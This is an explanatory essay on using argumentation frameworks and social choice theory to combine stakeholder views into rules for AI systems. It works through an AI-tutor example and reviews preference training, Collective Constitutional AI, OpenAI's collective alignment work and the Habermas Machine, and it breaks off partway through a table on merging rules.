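# Using computational argumentation to combine conflicting stakeholder views into rules for AI systems

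## What problem do argumentation frameworks address, and how do they work?

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents a dispute as a network of arguments and uses a fixed procedure to work out which of them a reasonable person could accept together. Logicians and computer scientists developed it from around 1990, mainly to model reasoning from incomplete information, where a new fact can overturn an old conclusion. Researchers have since applied it to groups of people who disagree. An AI system's stakeholders, the people it affects, are such a group because they seldom want the same rules for it.

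### Rules for AI systems

The companies that build large AI models now write specifications, which are written or formal statements of how those models should behave. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has the Model Spec, which *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) describes as a written set of rules, values and behavioural expectations. The update added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Its competitor Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the document as a detailed account of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, with a crucial role in training.

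Some rules in the Model Spec are hard limits that neither users nor developers can override, but many more are defaults that they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should supply the plan without first demanding an ethical justification. Someone might object that tobacco kills people. Two other people might support the rule for unrelated reasons, one because adults are entitled to run their own lives and the other because a software company shouldn't police a lawful trade. If the user is sixteen, the first reason no longer applies but the second still might, so the two supporters may disagree.

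People who disagree about a rule usually also disagree about the reasons for it, and agreement on a rule can hide disagreement about the reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that models often work where no single answer is acceptable to everyone, and that intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make. It also reports that people can often reach real consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. That is encouraging, but the report is about colleagues at one firm, who have more in common than parents, teachers and pupils do. The public-input exercises that AI companies have run so far mostly collect people's positions without recording how one reason bears on another.

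Consider a school that is about to give its pupils an AI tutor. Somebody proposes a rule:

- R: the tutor should tell the teacher when a pupil asks it to write graded work.

A parent objects:

- P: reporting breaks pupils' privacy.

Others reply to the parent:

- S: pupils are told in advance.
- L: the school is entitled to check graded work.
- E: the report is only a flag, with no conversation text.

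When stakeholders disagree about whether the tutor's specification should include R, an argumentation framework records that P is an objection to R and that S, L and E are replies to P. A vote would give an answer, but it would ignore how these arguments are related.

### Arguments and attacks

The standard model comes from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs of them, so that attacks ⊆ AR × AR. The pair (A, B) means that A attacks B. On paper the framework is a directed graph, with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack; "argument map" will do in plain speech. For the tutor,

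AR = {R, P, S, L, E}
attacks = {(P, R), (S, P), (L, P), (E, P)}.

R is a proposal, not an argument, but this makes no difference to the mathematics, because the framework records only which arguments attack which others. It leaves out what the arguments mean, how they are worded, who made them and how plausible they are.

Dung's guiding idea is the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. He illustrates it with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says their governments cannot negotiate because the other's government does not recognise his. The second replies that the first speaker's government does not recognise his either. These arguments attack each other, so neither side has won. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. This argument attacks the second speaker's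 reply, and if the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins. The second speaker might have had a good answer, so accepting an argument in this theory means only that it withstands the objections on record, which is weaker than finding it true.

A *semantics* is a rule for deciding which sets of arguments in a framework one may accept together, and each set that passes is an *extension*. Dung builds several semantics out of two simple notions. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another member (or itself). A set *defends* an argument if it counterattacks every attacker of that argument. Write F(X) for the set of all arguments that X defends. The main definitions then follow quickly:

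- An *admissible* set is conflict-free and defends all its own members, so X ⊆ F(X).
- A *complete* extension is an admissible set that also includes everything it defends, so X = F(X).
- The *grounded* extension is the smallest complete extension. It holds only what one cannot avoid accepting.
- A *preferred* extension is an admissible set to which one can add nothing without losing admissibility.
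- A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

Admissibility is the central condition. An admissible set of arguments is like a position that someone can defend in public, because it contains no contradictions and answers every objection. The empty set is always admissible, since it contains nothing to defend. Completeness also requires a set to include every argument it defends, so the empty set is not complete if any argument is unattacked.

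For the grounded extension there is a procedure that one can carry out with a pencil. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *An introduction to argumentation semantics*, describe it as a way of labelling every argument "in", "out" or "undecided":

1. Label "in" every argument that has no attackers.
2. Label "out" every argument that an "in" argument attacks.
3. Among the arguments still without a label, label "in" any whose attackers are all "out", and then label "out" whatever these new arguments attack.
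4. Repeat step 3 until a round changes nothing. Whatever still has no label is undecided.

Suppose the framework contains only three of the tutor arguments, P, R and S, where P attacks R and S attacks P. Nothing attacks S, so S is in. S attacks P, so P is out. R's only attacker, P, is out, so R is in. In symbols, F(∅) = {S}, F({S}) = {S, R}, and F({S, R}) = {S, R}, so the process stops. The grounded extension is {S, R}, so the tutor reports.

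S brings R back in by defeating P, the objection to it, without adding any support for R's merits. Adding L and E does not change the result. S, L and E come in on the first round, which puts P out, and R comes in on the second. The extra replies would matter if the parent found an unanswerable objection to S, because L and E would still keep P out. The number of people who support an argument has no effect, so P would be out even if a thousand parents signed it.

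This is the main difference from a vote, and it may well be alarming. If telling pupils about a breach of privacy does not stop it from being a breach, the arrow from S to P should not be there, and the calculation will not correct that error. In *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin divide the work into three steps. Someone constructs the arguments and attacks from what is known, a semantics picks out the acceptable arguments, and someone reads off the acceptable conclusions. Dung's theory covers only the middle step, and they consider it an oversimplification to treat the theory as sufficient by itself. For example, it has no arrow for support and no way to mark a premise as an assumption, though later versions add both.

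### When two arguments attack each other

In the three-argument example, every semantics gives the same answer. This follows from Dung's proof that a framework with no infinite chain of attacks has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. A finite framework meets this condition exactly when it has no cycles, as *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Chen and Endriss, 2017) notes in studying how to merge several people's frameworks into one. The choice of semantics therefore makes no difference in a finite framework without cycles.

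In real disputes, arguments can attack each other in a cycle. In the textbook example, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. Each attacks the other, so the labelling procedure has no unattacked argument to start from, and the grounded extension is empty. But there are two preferred extensions, each containing one of the arguments, because each argument defends itself by attacking the other.

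The same thing happens to the tutor if the parent insists that advance notice is worthless when pupils cannot refuse, and that the breach of privacy therefore counts against S as much as S counts against it. S and P then attack each other, while P still attacks R. This example leaves out L and E for now.

| | S attacks P, P attacks R | S and P attack each other, P attacks R |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-free | ∅, {S}, {P}, {R}, {S, R} | ∅, {S}, {P}, {R}, {S, R} |
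| Admissible | ∅, {S}, {S, R} | ∅, {S}, {P}, {S, R} |
| Complete | {S, R} | ∅, {P}, {S, R} |
| Grounded | {S, R} | ∅ |
| Preferred | {S, R} | {P} and {S, R} |
| Stable | {S, R} | {P} and {S, R} |

With the one extra arrow, the framework no longer gives a clear result. Under grounded semantics, the school has no collective view on anything, including the reporting rule. Under preferred semantics, it has two coherent positions, one with the rule and one without, and must find some other way to choose between them. A cautious body that writes binding rules might prefer the grounded outcome because it contains nothing contestable, though it may also be empty. The preferred extensions are more useful to someone who wants to see what the sides are.

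An outside argument can break the deadlock. If we restore L, which nothing attacks, then L is in, P is out, and the status of S and R follows. Dung's example of the quarrelling governments has the same structure, where the charge of terrorism corresponds to L.

In an odder case, grounded and preferred semantics give different results for R. Suppose one person answers P by claiming that the pupils themselves have consented, while another claims that pupils are too young to consent and that what matters is their parents' permission, which the school has. The two replies attack each other, and both attack P. The grounded extension is again empty, but there are two preferred extensions, one for each reply, and R belongs to both. Baroni and colleagues call this "floating" acceptance. People who accept either reply also accept the reporting rule, but they disagree about why. Someone who cares only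 about the tutor's behaviour will probably want the rule in the specification. Someone who expects the school to justify the rule to an angry parent may hesitate, because the school has two justifications that contradict each other.

Stable semantics is the most demanding because it leaves no argument undecided, and sometimes no set of arguments satisfies it. If A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, there is no stable extension, and the only preferred extension is the empty set. Dung argued that a correctly described problem can lack a stable solution, whereas many logicians of the time took such a failure as a sign of a bug in the knowledge base. He imagined three people, each in love with the next one around the circle, so that any couple they form will break up. Some disputes over AI rules may also have no stable solution, in which case an empty result would describe them accurately.

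Chen and Endriss note that every argumentation framework has exactly one grounded extension, which is nonempty exactly when at least one argument has no attacker. Every framework also has at least one preferred extension. It may have no stable extension, but any stable extension is also preferred.

### The discursive dilemma

The discussion so far assumes a single argument map. Stakeholders hold different sets of opinions, which have to be combined. The obvious method is a majority vote on each question, but it has a defect that isn't specific to argumentation frameworks.

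Suppose a teacher, a parent and a pupil all agree that the tutor should report if and only if reports both help the teacher grade fairly and respect pupils' privacy. They answer as follows.

| | Reports help fair grading | Reports respect privacy | The tutor should report (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | yes | yes | yes |
| Parent | yes | no | no |
| Pupil | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

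Each person is consistent, but the majority is inconsistent because it accepts both conditions and rejects the rule that follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma, which *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) generalized. The puzzle came from legal scholars, who had noticed that a court of three judges could find by majority that a valid contract existed and that the defendant had breached it, but also find by majority that the defendant was not liable.

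A group in this position can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, or it can vote on the conclusion and ignore the premises. In the tutor case, the first method leads the group to accept R and the second leads it to reject R. The lawyers' puzzle was about this choice of procedure, whereas List and Pettit drew the broader lesson that voting question by question can make a group irrational even when its members are rational. Mongin (2012) insists that these are two different problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* points out that the broader problem doesn't require a distinction between premises and conclusion and can arise for any set of logically connected questions.

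List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can avoid this problem if it must meet three modest-looking conditions. Universal domain requires the rule to accept any combination of individually rational opinions. Anonymity requires it to treat all participants alike. Systematicity requires the collective answer to each proposition to depend only on the individual answers to that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. No rule that meets all three, including simple majority and supermajority voting, can guarantee collective judgments that are complete, consistent and closed under logical deduction. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people whose agenda contains two independent propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction.

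The group therefore has to give something up, and List and Pettit go through the options. If people can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes all stand to one side of those who say no, then majority voting among an odd number of people reproduces the opinions of the person in the middle, which are consistent. No ordering of the teacher, the parent and the pupil has this property. The group can also appoint someone to decide, or it can abandon systematicity by giving some propositions priority and deriving the rest from them, as voting on the premises does. This last option looks the most attractive for writing rules because it leaves the group with reasons that support its decision.

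Voting on the premises can also produce a decision that every voter opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition passes by two votes to one, so a vote on the premises would commit them to it.

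The choice is between aggregating conclusions and aggregating reasons. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List describes the two extremes as theories of politics. On what he calls the minimal liberal account, a group should decide collectively only what to do, and people may keep their reasons private. On the comprehensive deliberative account, the group should also decide on the reasons. The minimal account is appealing when people have deep moral differences and only need to live under the same rule.

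For an AI specification, there is a strong practical argument on the other side, because a rule for an AI system has to cover situations that nobody voted on. If the school records only that two out of three people rejected R, the developer learns very little. If it also records that the parent objected only on privacy grounds, E becomes relevant, because a flag with no conversation text might satisfy the parent, whose vote would then let the revised rule pass. The vote on the conclusion alone did not reveal this possible compromise. The group still need not settle every reason by majority, and the example of the three workers shows the risk of doing so mechanically.

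Argumentation frameworks are one way of aggregating reasons, but a group that uses them must still choose what to aggregate. It can merge its members' argument maps into a single map and then compute which arguments are acceptable, or its members can each decide which arguments to accept and then vote on those decisions. Either way, the group can avoid List and Pettit's impossibility result only by relaxing at least one of the theorem's conditions.

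### Three tests

Stakeholders who are asked to trust any method for combining their views can reasonably want to know whether it can be gamed (manipulability), whether they can follow how it reached its result (transparency), and whether that result reflects what they think (faithfulness).

A method is *manipulable* if a participant can get a preferred result by misreporting a view. Voting on the premises gives the group reasons for its decision, but it is manipulable. The parent in the table above thinks that reports help fair grading but does not want the rule. By answering no to the question about grading, the parent turns a majority of two to one in favour into two to one against. One of the conditions for R then fails, so R fails too. In a majority vote on R alone, the parent could have gained nothing by lying.

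*Transparency* means that the people affected can see why the method gave its result and can check the steps. The grounded labelling makes this easy, at least on a small map. R is in because P is out, P is out because S is in, and S is in because nobody answered it. A parent who dislikes the result can see that they could challenge it by answering S. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues, 2024) contrasts argumentation with the statistical clustering on Polis, a platform where citizens post comments and approve one another's. The comments that represent a cluster of voters may contradict each other, and the results generally come without an explanation. The researchers consider this lack of explanation highly problematic for anything that informs political decisions. Preferred semantics is harder to check than grounded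 semantics. Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension is NP-complete, so the work can grow very quickly with the size of the map.

*Faithfulness* is how closely the combined result matches what the participants hold and why they hold it. Bernreiter and colleagues offer a measure for part of this. Suppose a voter i approves a set of arguments A(i), and let π be a preferred extension, which they treat as a coherent point of view. Then π represents the voter to the degree

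|π ∩ A(i)| / |A(i)|,

the share of the approved arguments that π contains. They tried this on a real Polis discussion of electoral reform in Canada, after adding the attacks between comments by hand. A voter who approved three comments might find one of them in one extension, two in another and all three in a third, for scores of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Not everyone can score 1. Seven voters approved all three of the comments in favour of proportional representation and also one in praise of the existing first-past-the-post system, which on the researchers' map conflicts with one of the three. The best that any coherent point of view can do for those seven is 3/4.

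So even a perfect method will misrepresent people who contradict themselves. The tutor table is more troubling, because everyone in it is consistent. The majority line matches six of the nine individual answers, more than any other line could, but it is inconsistent. A consistent line can match at most five, and only the teacher's, the parent's and the pupil's own lines do, so choosing the most faithful consistent result here means choosing one person's answers.

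## How do votes and preference data become AI rules today?

A school that wants rules for its AI tutor can hold a vote. AI companies already settle much of their models' behavior through very large numbers of small votes, in which paid workers choose the better of two answers. Voting is inexpensive, works with thousands of people, and has been studied mathematically for more than two hundred years. Argumentation frameworks are worth the extra effort only if they offer something that the best voting methods do not.

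### Three ways to count

Suppose the school has three candidate rules for what the tutor does when a pupil asks it to write graded work:

- R: tell the teacher every time.
- W: warn the pupil the first time and tell the teacher the second time.
- N: refuse all help with graded work and tell nobody.

The teacher wants to know what is going on. The parent cares about privacy and likes W least because it would require the tutor to keep a record of each pupil's requests. The pupil wants a second chance and, failing that, prefers an unhelpful tutor to one that informs on pupils.

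| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | R | W | N |
| Parent | N | R | W |
| Pupil | W | N | R |

*Pairwise majority* compares the options two at a time. If one option beats every other, it is hard to argue that it should lose. Here R beats W by two votes to one, W beats N by two to one, and N beats R by two to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. Whichever rule the school adopts, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. If "beats" is read as "attacks", the cycle is the same graph as the three arguments that attack one another in a circle. The only preferred extension of that graph is empty, so argumentation does not automatically resolve cycles either.

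The *Borda count* gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. With three options, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. R, W and N each get three points, so they tie.

Under *approval voting*, people tick every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most ticks wins. The rankings in the table can therefore produce different winners, depending on how many options each person ticks. If the teacher ticks R and W while the other two tick only their favourites, W wins. If the parent ticks N and R while the others tick only their favourites, R wins. Even so, approval voting is useful when there are many options, because ticking is much less work than ranking, and ranking three hundred proposals would be impractical.

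Under the Borda count, an option that nobody ranks first can also change which of the other options wins. If the school polls all its parents, 60% of them might rank R first, N second and W third, while the other 40% rank N first, W second and R third. Per hundred parents, N gets 140 points, R gets 120 and W gets 40, so N wins even though 60% of parents prefer R to both alternatives. If the school withdraws W, R beats N by 60 to 40.

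In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer way of counting rankings would avoid all such trouble. Arrow considered rules that turn the rankings of a finite group into a group ranking of three or more options, and imposed these conditions:

- The rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings and always returns a complete group ranking without cycles.
- If everybody ranks x above y, so does the group.
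- The group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y, and not on where anyone puts a third option.

The only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, under which one fixed person's preferences always prevail. Pairwise majority violates the first condition and the Borda count violates the last. The theorem does not cover approval voting, which does not ask for rankings. Arrow's theorem is related to List and Pettit's theorem about voting on connected questions, and people tend to overstate both. Arrow showed that every non-dictatorial rule breaks some condition for some conceivable electorate, but we can infer little from this about how often it happens in real ones.

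### Preference training is an unannounced election

Most chatbots owe part of their behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The company fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score r, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the fit, the Bradley–Terry model, is

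P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

In the formula, each answer has a single score that doesn't depend on who is judging it. If two annotators disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, the formula treats their disagreement as random error around one shared opinion.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this does. They call anything that affects the annotators' choices but is missing from the data "hidden context", and the annotator's own values are a prime example. They proved that ordinary preference training then ranks the answers by Borda count. One can see why from the fit itself. Assume that annotators compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score. Let p(a, b) be the share of annotators who prefer a to b. The best fit satisfies, for every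 answer a,

Σ p(a, b) = Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))),

where both sums run over all the other answers b. The left side is the answer's Borda score per annotator, and a higher reward goes with a higher value on the right side. The rewards must therefore put the answers in the same order as the Borda scores.

If the school's parents are the annotators and R, N and W are the answers, the left side is 1.4 for N, 1.2 for R and 0.4 for W. Solving the equations gives N the highest reward, and the fitted model predicts that about 58% of parents prefer N to R, when in fact 40% do.

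N is a defensible winner. Nobody ranks it last, whereas two parents in five rank R last, and a committee that valued compromise might choose the Borda count for this reason. But no committee made that choice. The engineers picked a convenient statistical formula, and the ranking of N against R then depended on whether W was in the pool of answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number, so that disagreement is at least visible. In their experiments, it also made a chatbot less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

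The position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers cannot avoid aggregating people's preferences, so they should do it deliberately and draw on decades of research in social choice theory. The theory offers precise tests for an aggregation method, such as whether adding near-copies of an option can change the winner. This test matters more for chatbots than for elections because a language model can easily produce many near-copies of an answer. Applying the theory also requires developers to specify who votes, on what, and by which rule.

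*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. It shows that fitting these models with the standard Bradley–Terry formula can violate even unanimity, ranking answer A above answer B when every annotator prefers B. The paper then uses social choice theory to design rules that avoid this.

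A more basic objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to collect. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by its stakeholders. On this view, an AI tutor should behave as a good tutor does, even if the average annotator would prefer something else. Voting rules also don't settle who gets a vote. LaCroix argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) that a system can perform well and be transparent, yet still serve one group at the expense of another. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter for institutions, which have to decide whose interests count and how the people affected can contest the result.

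### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe is the first language model trained on principles that the public supplied collectively. The participants roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because such people had submitted confused or irrelevant proposals in pilots.

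The exercise ran on Polis, where participants could vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each statement. The organisers provided 21 example statements to start. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 38 votes per person. The paper gives this average as 34, which is the number of votes per submitted statement. After moderation 275 statements were left, so a typical participant had voted on perhaps one in seven of them.

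Polis then groups participants by how they voted. It treats each person's votes as a row of numbers and uses principal components analysis to find the two directions in which the rows differ most. This places every participant on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together. K-means clustering then divides the map into groups by assigning each person to the nearest group centre, moving each centre to the average position of its members, and repeating. In this case it found two groups.

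To select statements, the researchers used what Polis calls *group-aware consensus*. For a statement s, it is the product over all groups g of the estimated chance that a member of the group agrees:

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s).

Since the formula multiplies the groups' agreement rates, low agreement in one group gives a statement a low score, however small that group is. For example, with one group of 900 people and another of 100, a statement that 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one support has 83% support overall but scores only 0.18. It ranks far below a statement that 75% of each group supports, which scores 0.56. This protects minorities in a way that the Borda count and approval voting do not, but only minorities that the clustering finds, so a minority scattered across both groups gets no protection.

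The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it. The researchers based that number on document length rather than on a democratic principle. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and they knew their training method worked with a document of that size, so they went down the list until they had 95 ideas too.

Turning the votes into rules took a good deal of editing. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, the Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria the two organisations had set in advance. Researchers then merged similar statements by hand and rewrote them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The researchers say they are unsure whether removing duplicates was right, since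 keeping them might have represented majority opinion better.

The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity", reasoning that a constitution cannot give a model the means to report anything. They might well have removed the school's rule R too, in which case the participants would never have voted on the question the school needs to settle.

The vote then removed most of what people disagreed about. It rejected one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the two groups did not agree on either. The resulting constitution therefore does not settle that dispute, though a chatbot will still encounter it. The method also did not check that the surviving statements were consistent with each other, so it does not prevent the discursive dilemma. Huang and colleagues say they left trade-offs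 between conflicting principles to the model.

In Anthropic's training method, a second model judges which of two responses better fits a principle, and a preference model is trained on those judgments. In the original version of the method, each comparison uses one principle drawn at random. The principles take the place of the annotators, and the preference model gets no information about which principle produced a given judgment. By the mathematics above, training probably resolves conflicts between principles by something close to a Borda count, with each principle as a voter.

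The team trained one model on the public constitution and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. The two documents shared roughly half their concepts, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

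The harmlessness results are unclear. Huang and colleagues report ratings of 0 for the public model and 22 for the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, a gap they call only just significant, but their table labels the same row "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning. Anthropic reports no significant difference. The oddest result is that the public model's answers to opinion polls were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans, whether conservative or liberal, than the other model's were. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which would fit its constitution's emphasis on impartiality. This is not necessarily a failure, since people may well want a chatbot that does not talk as they do, but it shows that being faithful to people's rules is different from resembling their opinions. None of these results shows whether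 the model follows its constitution, and the team had no direct measure of that.

Anthropic's staff, not the participants, decided what went into the company's products. Anthropic reported in its Claude 3 model card (2024) that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's actual constitution.

### OpenAI's rankings and Microsoft's draft

OpenAI gathered public opinion differently. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilots with around 1,000 people, and in August 2025 the company published the results of a larger effort to turn such input into changes to the Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants did not read the Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on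 sensitive subjects and explained the rankings in writing. They also scored ready-made grading criteria and wrote some of their own.

To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec's text. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. If the figure counts pairs of responses, as is common for rankings, random orderings would agree half the time, so 80% is good but leaves plenty of disagreement. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had learned from data about human preferences, which may have affected how it interpreted the Spec.

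The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into amendments to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed amendments, and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' written explanations supported, opposed or were unrelated to each one. The researcher caught things the automated method missed, such as participants' wish for the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher could not read explanations from a million people.

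OpenAI's internal reviewers then made the final choices. They adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. They weighed the participants' preferences against safety policy and against risks that a person judging a single conversation would not notice, such as mass political manipulation. Those concerns are a fair reason not to treat the rankings as binding, but they also meant that the company decided the rules and used the public's input only as evidence. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It focused on preferences that most of them shared and left their disagreements for later research.

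OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the company's continuing investments. The main newcomer in 2026 was Microsoft, whose *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) announced a draft code of conduct for its models in September and invited comments. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that the 37-page draft aimed to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence and would guide model development in 2027 and beyond. By early December, Microsoft had apparently published neither a revised code nor a tally of the responses. Such a consultation can gather better reasons than a vote because people can write what they like. But unless the drafters publish a rule for weighing those reasons, outsiders cannot tell why a given comment did or did not change the text.

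### Machines that write the compromise

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new texts, whereas a vote can only choose among existing ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might share, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system runs a simulated election on the predicted rankings, using a method designed to handle Condorcet cycles, and shows the group the leading drafts. The members rank these drafts and criticise the winner, which the system then revises in response.

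In the experiments, which involved 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Members' views often moved closer together afterwards. In an analysis of the texts, successful statements accommodated dissenters while keeping to the majority position. This method is probably the best existing answer to the complaint that voting ignores reasons. For example, after the parent objects on privacy grounds, the next draft may limit the report to a flag with no conversation text, an option that was not on the ballot.

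But 56 to 44 is a modest edge, and the groups were discussing British social and political questions. A rule for an AI system has to work in cases its authors did not foresee, which is harder than producing a paragraph that five people like. The revised text also doesn't show how each criticism was handled. If the parent's objection has no effect, there is no record of whether somebody answered it or the language model left it out.

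An argumentation framework would keep that record, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes using one in its public-input work. They describe votes, rankings, written explanations and editing by staff, but no graph of attacks and no semantics. Other developers may have tried formal argumentation without publicising it. Of the two, OpenAI came closer when it used its reasoning model to sort explanations by whether they supported or opposed a proposed change. Drawn as a graph, the result is a star in which every reason points at the proposal and none points at another reason. The parent's privacy objection would fit in this graph, but the reply about advance notice could appear only as another reason for the rule.

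## What happens when stakeholders' argument maps are merged attack by attack?

Suppose the school lets its stakeholders draw the arrows themselves. The teacher, the parent and the pupil receive the same list of arguments, R, P, S, L and E, and each submits the attacks they think hold. The school then has three argument maps and needs one. The simplest way to merge them is to hold a vote on every possible arrow.

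### Voting on each arrow

A *quota rule* with quota q keeps an attack if at least q participants submitted it. If N(a) is the set of people who submitted the attack a, the merged map is

{a : |N(a)| ≥ q}.

With n participants, a strict majority rule sets q to the smallest whole number above n/2, and the unanimity rule sets it to n. Nomination sets it to 1, so the merged map is the union of everything anyone submitted. This has some appeal if a group should take seriously any conflict that even one member sees.

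Chen and Endriss, in *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, judge merging rules by six axioms adapted from voting theory:

- **Anonymous**: if the participants swap maps with one another, the result stays the same.
- **Neutral**: two attacks with the same supporters meet the same fate.
- **Independent**: whether an attack survives depends only on who submitted that attack, whatever those people submitted elsewhere.
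- **Monotonic**: extra support never knocks out an attack that was already in.
- **Unanimous**: an attack that everybody submitted is in.
- **Grounded**: an attack that nobody submitted is out. (The word has nothing to do with the grounded extension here.)

The quota rules are the only rules that satisfy all six, so anyone who finds the whole list reasonable only has to choose the number q.

### Everyone accepts the rule, and the merged map rejects it

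All three stakeholders agree that the privacy objection attacks the reporting rule and that there is a good reply to it, but they disagree about which reply is good. The teacher relies on the school's right to check graded work, the parent on the fact that the report is only a flag, and the pupil on the advance notice.

| | Attacks | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | P→R, L→P | {R, S, L, E} |
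| Parent | P→R, E→P | {R, S, L, E} |
| Pupil | P→R, S→P | {R, S, L, E} |
| Majority (quota 2) | P→R | {P, S, L, E} |
| Nomination (quota 1) | P→R, L→P, E→P, S→P | {R, S, L, E} |

Majority voting keeps the objection, which has three supporters, and drops every reply, because each has only one. P is then unanswered, so R is rejected in the merged map, even though all three people the school consulted want the rule. A quota of three gives the same result. This is another case of the discursive dilemma, with attacks between arguments in place of premises.

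Nomination keeps the replies, so R is accepted, but the method fails on other maps. Suppose only two people take part. The teacher submits P→R and S→P. The parent thinks the breach of privacy makes advance notice worthless but does not consider it reason enough to give up the rule, so the parent submits only P→S. Both accept R, the teacher because S defeats P and the parent because nothing attacks R. In the union, S and P attack each other, and P attacks R. Each of the three arguments has an attacker, so the grounded extension leaves R undecided.

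A fourth argument can lead to a worse result, in which the merged map rejects R even though both participants accept it. Let C be the argument that pupils cannot refuse to use the tutor. The teacher again submits P→R and S→P, and the pupil submits only C→S. In the union, C is in, so S is out, so P is in, so R is out. This map has no cycle, so every semantics gives the same verdict.

In their 2017 conference paper, Chen and Endriss remarked that nomination preserves the acceptability of an argument when there are at most three arguments. The two-person example with three arguments shows that this is false for the grounded semantics. In the later journal version, they make the claim for strict majority voting instead, and it is true for that rule.

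### What the theorems rule out

Chen and Endriss proved that no rule worth using can avoid both the failures seen with majority and nomination if it treats each attack independently. They examine which properties of a map a rule *preserves*. A rule preserves a property if the merged map must have it whenever every participant's map does.

| If every participant's map has this property | and the rule satisfies these conditions | then these rules preserve it |
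|---|---|---|
| A given set is conflict-free | Grounded | All of them |
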